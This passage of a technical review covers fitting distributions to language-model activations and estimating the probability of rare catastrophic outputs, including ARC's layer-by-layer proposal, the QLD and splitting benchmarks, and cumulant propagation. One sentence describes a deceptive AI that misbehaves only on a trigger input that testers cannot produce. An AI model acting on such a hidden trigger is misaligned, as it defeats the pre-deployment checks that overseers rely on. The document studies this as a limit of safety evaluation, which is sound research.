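If a fitted model is accurate, the network's later layers should respond to activation vectors generated from it as they do to real ones. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment on an early layer of GPT-2 Small in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*. They moved a real activation towards a target vector in 100 small steps and recorded how far the activations after the final layer had moved. These usually change little at first and then jump. The jump comes earlier when the target is another real activation than when it is a random point, so its timing indicates how closely a target resembles real activations.

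The experiment used 1,000 moves for each kind of target. The last column gives the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of jumps for that kind of target and the one for real targets. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical.

| Target | Average step of the jump | Gap from real targets |
|---|---|---|
| Another real activation | 41.1 | 0 |
| Draw from one Gaussian with the real mean and covariance | 52.5 | 0.45 |
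| SAE features replaced by others that are on about as often | 49.6 | 0.28 |
| Features chosen to match the real angles as well | 43.5 | 0.11 |

The third row is the closest to a draw from the independent-features model, since it ignores which features belong together. It copies the number of active features and their strengths from a real activation, which gives it an advantage over a true draw. It does better than the single Gaussian, so SAE features capture something that the covariance does not.

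The fourth row starts from the strongest feature and chooses the others so that their angles to it match those in a real activation. Its improvement over the third row suggests that features active together have related directions, which independent draws do not reproduce. Part of the improvement is due to distance, because the vectors in the third row lie farther from the starting point, and adjusting the step size for this shrinks the difference between the two rows.

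All three kinds of made-up vector, including those that matched the angles, failed a second test. Moving a real activation a small distance in a random direction had little effect on the final layer. The region in which such moves had little effect was smaller around the made-up vectors. One possible explanation is that the network corrects small errors around the activations it normally produces.

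The experiment covers one early layer of a small model, and nobody appears to have repeated it with samples from a complete independent-features model, including the noise. Later work has mostly tested reconstructions. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) replaced activations in Llama 8B with SAE reconstructions, which raised the model's prediction loss by 0.198. They also mixed each activation half and half with noise and used a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into realistic samples, to restore it. Replacing the original activations with the restored ones raised the loss by 0.051.

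This comparison favours the diffusion model's description of the activations, but the SAE has to compress an activation into about 50 numbers, while the diffusion model receives all 4,096 entries with noise added. Neither result shows how the network would respond to a vector drawn from scratch.

### Rival models on held-out data

Comparing cross-entropy on held-out activations would test the whole model at once. For the independent-features model, one can normally compute only the variational bound, which overestimates the cross-entropy. A better score than a rival's therefore shows that the model fits the activations better, but the overestimate might explain a worse one.

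Published comparisons mostly measure usefulness instead. *From Directions to Regions* trained mixtures of Gaussian clusters on 100 million activations from each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Llama 3.1 8B. The mixtures had 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 clusters, each with ten directions of its own. Training maximised the likelihood, so the density of held-out activations would be easy to compute.

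One test measured how well a method isolates the part of the activations that holds a particular fact, such as which continent a city is on. The mixtures scored 4 to 15 points higher than public SAEs on all eight combinations of task and model. In Gemma, the cluster centres alone were enough for the three geography tasks. On a multiple-choice task, using only the centres cut the score from 80 to 39, so the variation inside clusters also mattered.

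This is evidence that activations gather in regions with different local structure. It is weaker evidence about how the two families compare as densities, because the largest Llama mixture stores about 1.4 billion numbers, while 32,000 feature directions take about 130 million, and a cross-entropy comparison should use models of similar size. Concepts also spread over several clusters. Of 670 clusters the researchers examined, 61% had a close neighbour with the same theme.

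Luo and colleagues trained their diffusion models on a billion activations without making any assumption about features. They judged the samples by the Fréchet distance, which is 0 when two sets of vectors match.

| Source of vectors | Llama 1B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Real activations, training against validation | 0.22 | 2.60 |
| Largest diffusion model | 0.53 | 5.93 |
| SAE reconstructions | 1.99 | 6.91 |

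The Fréchet distance compares only means and covariances. A single Gaussian with the right mean and covariance would score about as well as the first row, although it has no non-Gaussian directions. The independent-features model could also score that well, because its noise term restores the variance that SAE reconstructions lose. So these figures show that SAE reconstructions are a poor stand-in for activations, but not whether independent features plus noise would also be a poor one.

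Diffusion models may well have the lowest cross-entropy. Their training loss fell steadily with more computation, and the gap between the loss and its estimated minimum halved with every 60-fold increase. But the largest diffusion model for Llama 1B had 3.3 billion parameters, more than Llama 1B itself, though it described only one layer. A diffusion model also gives no simple formula for the distribution of a read-out, so it cannot replace the independent-features model in calculations done without samples.

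### Whether the network uses the features

Even if a layer passed all five checks, the network might not compute with the fitted features. An activation can contain a feature because the input contained it, and the feature has no effect on the output if no later weight uses its direction. Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on six levels, from its presence in the activations to an explanation of the network's computation. A statistical fit supports claims at the lower levels. Shi and colleagues also report that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several common tests.

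SAE features also vary from one training run to the next. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) trained nine SAEs that differed only in their random seeds, and about 35% of the features in one SAE had no match in the other eight. The features that activated least often were the least likely to recur across SAEs, and these matter most for rare events.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that two SAEs can reconstruct the same activations perfectly using very different directions. For example, if the activation is always av, where v is a fixed direction, one SAE can use two directions d_1 and d_2 that lie at 85° to v on opposite sides. Their sum points along v, so the SAE can reconstruct av exactly for positive a by giving each a strength of about 5.7a. It can use two more directions for negative a. A second SAE can do the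 same in a perpendicular plane that also contains v. Both SAEs then have zero error, but no direction in one has a cosine above 0.008 with any direction in the other.

Requiring the features' strengths to be independent removes this particular ambiguity. In the example, d_1 and d_2 are always active together with equal strengths, so the independent-features model would fit badly with them and well with v alone. Forré's uniqueness theorem establishes this more generally for exact fits. But the theorem only concerns which features describe the distribution, not whether the network uses them.

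Interventions provide more direct evidence. Liu and Han found that changing a small or medium number of ICA directions disturbed a chosen concept more selectively than changing SAE features did. The steering experiments on days and colours also changed the output in the expected way. However, statistical independence does not guarantee that features act separately. In *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), each SAE feature corresponded to at most one concept, judged by correlation, but changing a feature usually affected many.

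For estimating probabilities, it doesn't matter what the model's features mean. The next layer receives x and not the feature strengths, so any model with the right distribution of x gives the right probabilities for every output. In practice the distribution is only approximately right, and KL divergence does not weight errors by their effect on the output. Suppose the real activations have a standard deviation of 0.01 along some direction, the model's noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the next layer multiplies that direction by 100. The model then predicts a standard deviation of 10 where the true one is 1. This error adds 1.8 nats to the KL divergence, and it would add the same amount if the next layer ignored that direction.

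## Estimating rare outputs with the model

Nobody appears to have published an implementation of ARC's layer-by-layer method, so its estimates of rare events remain untested. ARC published two serious objections alongside the proposal. The closest experiments model only the final activations of small language models.

### From the input distribution to a probability

The Alignment Research Center treats the network M and the catastrophe detector C as one longer network that outputs 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. The method starts from a model P_0 of the inputs, refits the model after every step of this network, and takes the probability of a 1 from the final model. Wu calls such methods deduction-projection estimators. If the features are independent and the detector ends by comparing a read-out with a threshold, the last refit is unnecessary because convolution gives the probability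 of a 1 directly.

The answer depends on the choice of P_0. ARC suggests adding noise to training inputs, which spreads probability over many more inputs, although most of the catastrophic ones may be unrealistic. Testers could also write a program that turns random numbers into plausible dangerous inputs and use its output distribution as P_0. The estimate would then cover even inputs that the program produces only once in a trillion runs. Neither choice helps if a deceptive system misbehaves only on one particular input that the testers cannot produce, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that it expects someone to solve.

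The estimate could also guide training. In the version with a single Gaussian, ARC proposes searching for the input mean and covariance that maximize the estimated probability of catastrophe, then changing M to make that probability small. This is adversarial training against a whole distribution instead of individual inputs.

### How errors pass from layer to layer

Every refit introduces some error. If a single refit has a KL divergence of ε and all later steps are exact, the divergence at the output is at most ε, because processing two distributions in the same way never makes them easier to tell apart. This bound barely constrains the estimated probability of a rare event. Suppose the true probability is 10^-9 and ε is 10^-4 nats. Overestimating the probability as q adds only about q nats to the divergence, so the estimate could be as high as 10^-4. Underestimating it by a factor of e^k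 adds about k × 10^-9 nats, so the estimate could also be practically zero.

With several refits, even this guarantee disappears, because the total KL divergence can exceed the sum of the divergences at each refit. Take a feature of strength 5 that is on for one input in 10,000, with noise of σ = 0.1, and consider the event that the read-out along its direction exceeds 4. Suppose the fit at layer 1 wrongly gives the feature a probability of 10^-9. For this event, the divergence is about 0.001 nats. The fit at layer 2 then starts from a model in which the feature is almost never on, so dropping the feature adds a divergence of less than 10^-6 nats from that model. Only the noise can now push the read-out above 4, with a probability of about 10^-350. The divergence between the true distribution and the layer-2 model is 0.08 nats, about 75 times the sum of the two separate divergences. Minimising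 the layer-2 divergence does not correct this, because it compares the new model with the previous model, not with the network.

Over a series of refits, the largest change in any event's probability is at most the sum of the largest changes from each refit. A refit with divergence ε can change any probability by at most √(ε/2). In the earlier example, merging two features 5° apart gave a divergence of 0.0014 nats, which allows a change of 0.026. After a hundred such merges the bound is 2.6, which is useless because probabilities never differ by more than 1. Even with 10^-10 nats per refit, the bound after a hundred refits is 7 × 10^-4.

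These are worst cases, and errors in different layers might partly cancel. ARC objects that the method relies on this cancellation by implicitly treating the errors as uncorrelated. They may be correlated if the layers process the same information in related ways.

### A feature that matters only for the catastrophe

A fit can also miss the important feature at the first step. ARC gives the example of a "lethality" feature, which might be informative about catastrophes but almost useless for modelling typical inputs.

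Suppose the lethality feature is on for one input in a billion, with strength 2, and σ is 0.1. Including it lowers the cross-entropy by about 2 × 10^-7 nats. A feature of strength 1 that is on for 1% of inputs lowers it by about 0.44 nats, over two million times as much. A model with a limited number of features will therefore use them on common patterns. Because ARC's loss is computed without samples, it in principle includes the benefit of the lethality feature, but the rounding error of the grids would probably hide it.

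ARC would like to replace the KL divergence with a loss that is more sensitive to errors that change the probability of catastrophe, and describes defining this loss as one of the major open questions for the approach. This is difficult partly because a direction's importance depends on the later layers, which the calculation has not yet reached. Starting from an input distribution that makes catastrophes common would partly help, because the lethality feature would then be on often. But the resulting estimate would apply to that distribution, and converting it to an estimate for the original distribution would need a further calculation.

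### A network that computes the same thing twice

ARC also gives an example, due to Thomas Read, in which the layer-by-layer approach itself fails. Let h be a complicated function that gives 1 on half of all inputs and 0 on the rest, with no pattern that a simple model could detect. The first layer outputs the pair (x, h(x)). The second layer computes h(x) again from x and outputs 1 if the result matches the stored value. They always match, so the network always outputs 1.

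The model of the first layer's activations cannot represent how h(x) depends on x, so it treats h(x) as an independent coin flip. In the second layer, the recomputed value matches the coin flip half the time, so the estimate is 0.5.

An error of a factor of two would be harmless, but the error doubles with each function checked. If the first layer stores 40 such functions and the second checks all of them, the estimated probability that every check passes is 2^-40, or about 10^-12, while the true probability is 1. If passing every check led to a catastrophe, the method would give a probability near zero to a catastrophe that was certain to happen. Adding more features would not help, because no choice of directions reveals the dependence between x and h(x).

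ARC hopes to fix this by noticing that both layers perform the same computation and representing h(x) as one coin flip that both of them use. The estimate would then be 1. But the calculation would need a single model of the activations in all layers, since a model of one layer's activations doesn't capture how the previous layer produced them.

### A network that checks its own consistency

The other objection, which ARC credits to Eric Neyman, applies to modelling all the layers together. The activations a real network produces on a given input are always consistent with each other, because they all come from that input. A model of all the layers must either give some probability to inconsistent activations or give them none, and both options cause problems.

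If the model allows inconsistent activations, its estimates will be wrong for a network that checks for them. Suppose a network computes one of its layers twice and outputs 1 if the results disagree. The network never outputs 1, but the model predicts that it sometimes will.

The noise term makes the independent-features model give probability to events that can't happen, even when it describes only one layer. Suppose a neuron after a ReLU is exactly 0 on most inputs, and a later neuron switches on if that value is below −0.05. The later neuron never switches on, because a ReLU never outputs a negative number. But the model adds Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1, so on the inputs where the first neuron is 0, it gives the later neuron about a 31% chance of switching on.

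If the model allows only consistent activations, meaning those that some input produces, it corresponds to a distribution over inputs, and its estimate is the exact frequency of catastrophe under that distribution. ARC considers functions on N inputs. Each function is equally likely to be 0 everywhere or 1 on exactly one input, and no feasible computation can tell which. A sensible estimate of the probability that a random input gives 1 is 1/(2N), or about 4 × 10^-31 if N is 2^100. A consistent model can give a nonzero estimate only if it puts weight on the one special input. Nobody can find that input, so the estimate will generally be 0, and the model is no better than a search for bad inputs.

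ARC concludes that a good estimate may come from a set of averages that no probability distribution over activations could have, provided that nobody knows of a specific contradiction among them. Truncated cumulants need not match any real distribution, and by this argument that is an advantage, although it counted against them in the earlier comparison of families.

Both objections use networks built to make the method fail, so they do not show how large its errors would be on ordinary trained networks. Experiments have measured such errors only for a single layer.

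### Rare tokens in small language models

Wu and Hilton tested several ways to estimate how often a random input makes a transformer output a given target token. They used transformers with one, two and four layers. Each network multiplies its final activation vector, which has 512 entries, by a matrix to give each of 48,262 tokens a score, then outputs the token with the highest score.

The inputs came from eight distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal characters, Spanish words and fragments of Python code ending in a colon. Each token was drawn independently, apart from any fixed text. For each network and distribution, Wu and Hilton measured the true probabilities by running the network on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random inputs. They chose up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. Each estimator could run the network only about 65,536 times, which is too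 few for most of the targets to appear.

The estimator closest to the independent-features model is Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD). It records the final activation vectors for 65,536 inputs and whitens them. It then finds the shortest whitened vector that would make the network output the target, and splits every recorded vector into a part along that direction and a remainder. These two parts are uncorrelated, and QLD treats them as independent, so it can combine the first part of any vector with the remainder of any other. This gives 4.3 billion artificial vectors, and the estimate is the share of them that produce the target. QLD sorts the first parts so that it can count the vectors that produce the target without checking every pair.

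This is a model with two independent blocks, a single direction and the remaining 511 dimensions. It takes both distributions directly from the sample and has no noise term.

Wu and Hilton explain the gain with two independent standard normal numbers, a and b. If an event with probability 10^-9 depends only on a, recombination doesn't help, and QLD needs about a billion samples. If the event depends equally on a and b, for instance because it requires a + b to be large, about 32,000 samples are enough. If b counts twice as much as a, QLD needs about 100,000. If the event depended equally on three independent numbers, about 1,000 would be enough. A model with many independent features reduces the number further, but each additional feature adds an assumption that could be false.

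The other estimators were a single Gaussian, fitted to the difference between the target's score and the highest score, and two forms of importance sampling. Both forms favour inputs that raise the target's score, and give each success less weight if this made its input more likely. One changes the sampling probabilities at each token position separately, while the other takes a random walk through complete inputs.

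For a true probability p and an estimate q, Wu and Hilton measured the error as p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. This is zero for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for one that is ten times too high and 6.7 for one that is ten times too low. It is infinite for an estimate of zero, which several methods often gave, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. The average errors were:

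| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Single Gaussian | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The constant guess stands in for ordinary sampling, which would almost never produce these tokens. QLD was more accurate than the constant guess but less accurate than importance sampling on all three networks. For the four-layer network, QLD's error is equivalent to always overestimating by a factor of 23, compared with 36 for the constant guess and 11 for the random walk. The single Gaussian was barely better than the constant guess.

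The independence assumption was the main obstacle for QLD. When Wu and Hilton gave it many more samples, it improved and then levelled off, still behind importance sampling. An unequal split between the two parts would matter less as the sample grew, so the remaining error must come from treating dependent parts as independent.

They remained interested in methods like QLD because importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the rare output. Suppose a network outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen code, but treating the output as random gives that code a probability of 2^-256. Training a network to lower an importance-sampling estimate also amounts to ordinary adversarial training, whereas lowering an estimate from a fitted distribution might change the network's behaviour on inputs that no search has found.

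### The same test with different scoring

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the test on the same networks, input distributions and range of probabilities, and got a different ranking. They objected to adjusting the estimates with the true probabilities, which are unknown in practice, so they scored the raw estimates with a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero. They also fixed a bug in the published QLD code that affected its choice of direction.

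One version of their loss penalises estimates that are too high or too low by the same factor almost equally. For a factor r, the penalty is about 2√r + 2/√r − 4. The averages were:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, random walk | 456 | 453 | 380 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 225 | 443 | 707 |
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 |
| Splitting method (described below) | 17 | 51 | 28 |

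QLD now beat both forms of importance sampling on average. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no input that produced the target and so returned zero. The size of QLD's advantage depends on how heavily the loss penalizes a zero, which the researchers have to choose. Under much milder penalties, the importance-sampling methods moved closer to the others or swapped ranks with them.

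The results are less favourable to the independence assumption. Parulekar and Liu point out that QLD's two uncorrelated parts would be independent if the activations were Gaussian, but language-model activations have heavy tails and a few extreme dimensions. QLD's estimates were too high overall, and the error was largest for the rarest tokens. On the four-layer network, its average loss was 9.9 for targets with probabilities above about 5 × 10^-7 and 95 for those between about 10^-9 and 5 × 10^-9. Constant overestimates by factors of 46 and about 2,500, respectively, would give these losses.

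QLD would probably overestimate if the two parts that together produce the target tend not to occur in the same input. It pairs a first part from one input with a remainder from another, which creates vectors that real inputs rarely or never produce. Features that tend to occur together would make the estimates too low instead.

The paper's own estimator comes closer to a test of the independent-features model. It models the whitened activations as 512 independent numbers, each with a Student-t distribution, which is a bell curve with heavier tails. Undoing the whitening makes the activations a sum of 512 fixed directions with independent strengths, which is an independent-features model without noise. However, the directions come from the whitening, not from a search for directions whose strengths are actually independent.

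The target token's score must be higher than every other token's, so the event depends on too many directions for convolution on a grid. Parulekar and Liu instead use adaptive multilevel splitting. They start with 2,000 activation vectors and measure how close each comes to producing the target. They keep the closest 40%, copy these to restore the number to 2,000, and move the copies at random in a way that follows the fitted distribution. They repeat this until the vectors produce the target, then estimate the probability by multiplying the fractions kept in each round. Reaching a probability of 10^-9 takes about 23 rounds.

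The splitting method had the lowest loss in the table, but only narrowly on the two-layer network. Its advantage was mostly on the rarest tokens. For targets above 5 × 10^-7, QLD did better on the two- and four-layer networks. QLD also did better when the loss penalized underestimates more heavily, because its errors are mostly overestimates. The splitting method took 300 to 400 times as long per target.

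The model's accuracy depended strongly on the tails of the feature-strength distribution. On the two-layer network with hexadecimal inputs, Parulekar and Liu counted how many of 12 targets received an estimate at least 1,000 times too low. The count was 11 with Gaussian strengths and fell to 6, 1 and 0 with increasingly heavy tails. For two other input distributions, the shape of the tails made much less difference.

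They also replaced the independent strengths with ones that share a heavy tail, a form of shared scale that independent features cannot represent. This change removed the one remaining severe underestimate on the hexadecimal inputs. One target out of 12 is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with the earlier point that independent strengths make joint extremes look too rare.

At a probability of 10^-9, the benchmark's 4.3 billion reference runs contain only about four successes, so the reference value has an error of about 48%. The benchmark is also limited to tiny networks and single-token outputs. Most importantly for ARC's proposal, both studies fit a distribution to samples of the last activation vector. They therefore test how well one can estimate a rare event's probability from a fitted distribution, but not how much error builds up when one propagates the distribution through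 the network.

### Using sampling as the standard

Until 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had no particular benchmark for deciding whether an estimation method was good enough (*Competing with sampling*). It now compares a method's error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation.

ARC conjectures that every network architecture has a mechanistic estimator, meaning one that works from the network's structure and does not generalise from examples. The estimator takes the network's weights and an "explanation" of their structure, which can be about as long as the weights. If it is given as much computation as 10,000 runs of the network, its expected squared error should be no larger than that of averaging 10,000 random outputs. ARC calls this conjecture the matching sampling principle.

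ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but it illustrates the idea with a network that takes n-bit inputs. Suppose the explanation suggests an average output of 0, and the estimator runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1, while a mechanistic one would return 100/2^n. The mechanistic method counts the 100 known outputs as 1 but keeps the average of 0 for the other inputs, because the explanation gives no structural reason for them to produce 1 as well.

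An explanation could satisfy the principle trivially by containing the answer. To prevent this, ARC gives the network an additional input, the context, and requires the estimator to be accurate on average over random contexts. In a more practical version, a second algorithm builds the explanation while the network trains, using a similar amount of compute.

This standard avoids one weakness of the independent-features method, which fits each layer by minimising KL divergence without regard to the output. An error in some direction now counts only if it changes the answer. The standard also doesn't require the estimator to describe the activations with an actual probability distribution.

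### Cumulant propagation in wide random networks

The first major results came in May 2026, from cumulant propagation in networks with random weights and standard normal inputs. According to *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, the best versions of this method were about 1,000 times more efficient than sampling at width 256 with two hidden layers. With four hidden layers, the gain was 10 to 100 times for most settings.

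The method's advantage over sampling shrinks with depth. At eight hidden layers, the version that tracks cumulants up to order K = 4 did worse than sampling. The researchers conjecture that the squared error grows at most in proportion to (L/n)^K for a network with L hidden layers of width n, and their measurements roughly agree. Doubling the depth could then multiply the error by up to 16 when K is 4, while sampling error does not depend on depth. In narrow networks, tracking more cumulants can even make the estimate worse. For any fixed depth, the theory guarantees that the method matches or beats sampling once the network is wide enough.

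To test rare events, the researchers replaced the final ReLU with a threshold that output 1 if its input exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise. On networks of width 256 with four hidden layers, cumulant propagation with K = 3 took about as much computation as running 5,695 samples, which is too few to reliably detect an event much rarer than 2 × 10^-4. Cumulant propagation had a relative error below 30% for probabilities of about 2 × 10^-6. It beat every alternative until the probabilities fell to about 2 × 10^-8, below which no method did much better than guessing zero.

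One alternative to cumulant propagation used samples to estimate the mean and variance of the value before the threshold, then assumed that the value was Gaussian. Most of its error came from ignoring the third and higher cumulants. Another alternative also estimated the third cumulant from samples. It did better, but not as well as cumulant propagation, which calculates the third cumulant more accurately than sampling does. Even in random networks, whose activations are close to Gaussian, the small departures from a Gaussian matter for tail probabilities.

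### Trained networks and the possible role of features

These gains don't carry over to trained networks, whose sparse features can have large cumulants of every order. Suppose a feature is on for one input in 1,000, and its strength is scaled to have variance 1. Its third cumulant is about 32, its fourth about 1,000 and its sixth about a million, so cutting off the list at any order discards larger cumulants than it keeps.

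The Alignment Research Center (ARC) encountered this problem with a network that has one very wide hidden layer and trained output weights. ARC did not expect cumulant propagation to work there, because the largest cumulants need not be the low-order ones. It instead proposed an explanation that stores the coefficients of a polynomial approximation to the network's function, and it believed an algorithm could learn these coefficients during training. Calculating the output from the coefficients requires summing an infinite series, a problem ARC had only partly solved.

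Training with the estimates also provides some evidence of the difficulty. The researchers trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16 by minimising a loss calculated with cumulant propagation. This worked, but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training with comparable computation. They suggest the estimates may become less reliable as the weights move away from their random starting values.

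In May 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) compared its result to the base case of a proof by induction. The missing inductive step is the algorithm for updating the explanation during training. One idea is for the explanation to describe a structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a random draw. ARC doubts that this works exactly as stated. If the network begins by computing a hard-to-reverse function of its own weights, the explanation may need to describe the result of that function instead.

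Cumulant propagation selects what to store by order, not by direction, so feature directions are a natural way to express part of the explanation. One could describe the few sparse directions as features and carry cumulants for the remainder, instead of assuming that the remainder is Gaussian noise of equal size in every direction. Both parts could be passed exactly through a weight matrix. To estimate the distribution of a read-out, one would combine the convolution of the features' contributions with an approximation based on the remainder's cumulants. This is a possible design, not a published method, and it would still need a way to find the new features after each ReLU.

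Such a combination would not solve the problem of the network that computes h(x) twice, because cumulant propagation also summarises one layer at a time. Random networks like those tested avoid the problem because each layer's weights are drawn independently, so a layer is very unlikely to repeat an earlier layer's computation. ARC expects random recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every step, to be much harder. An explanation of a trained network that reuses a computation would have to include which quantities in different layers are the same, and a separate list of features for each layer does not contain that information.
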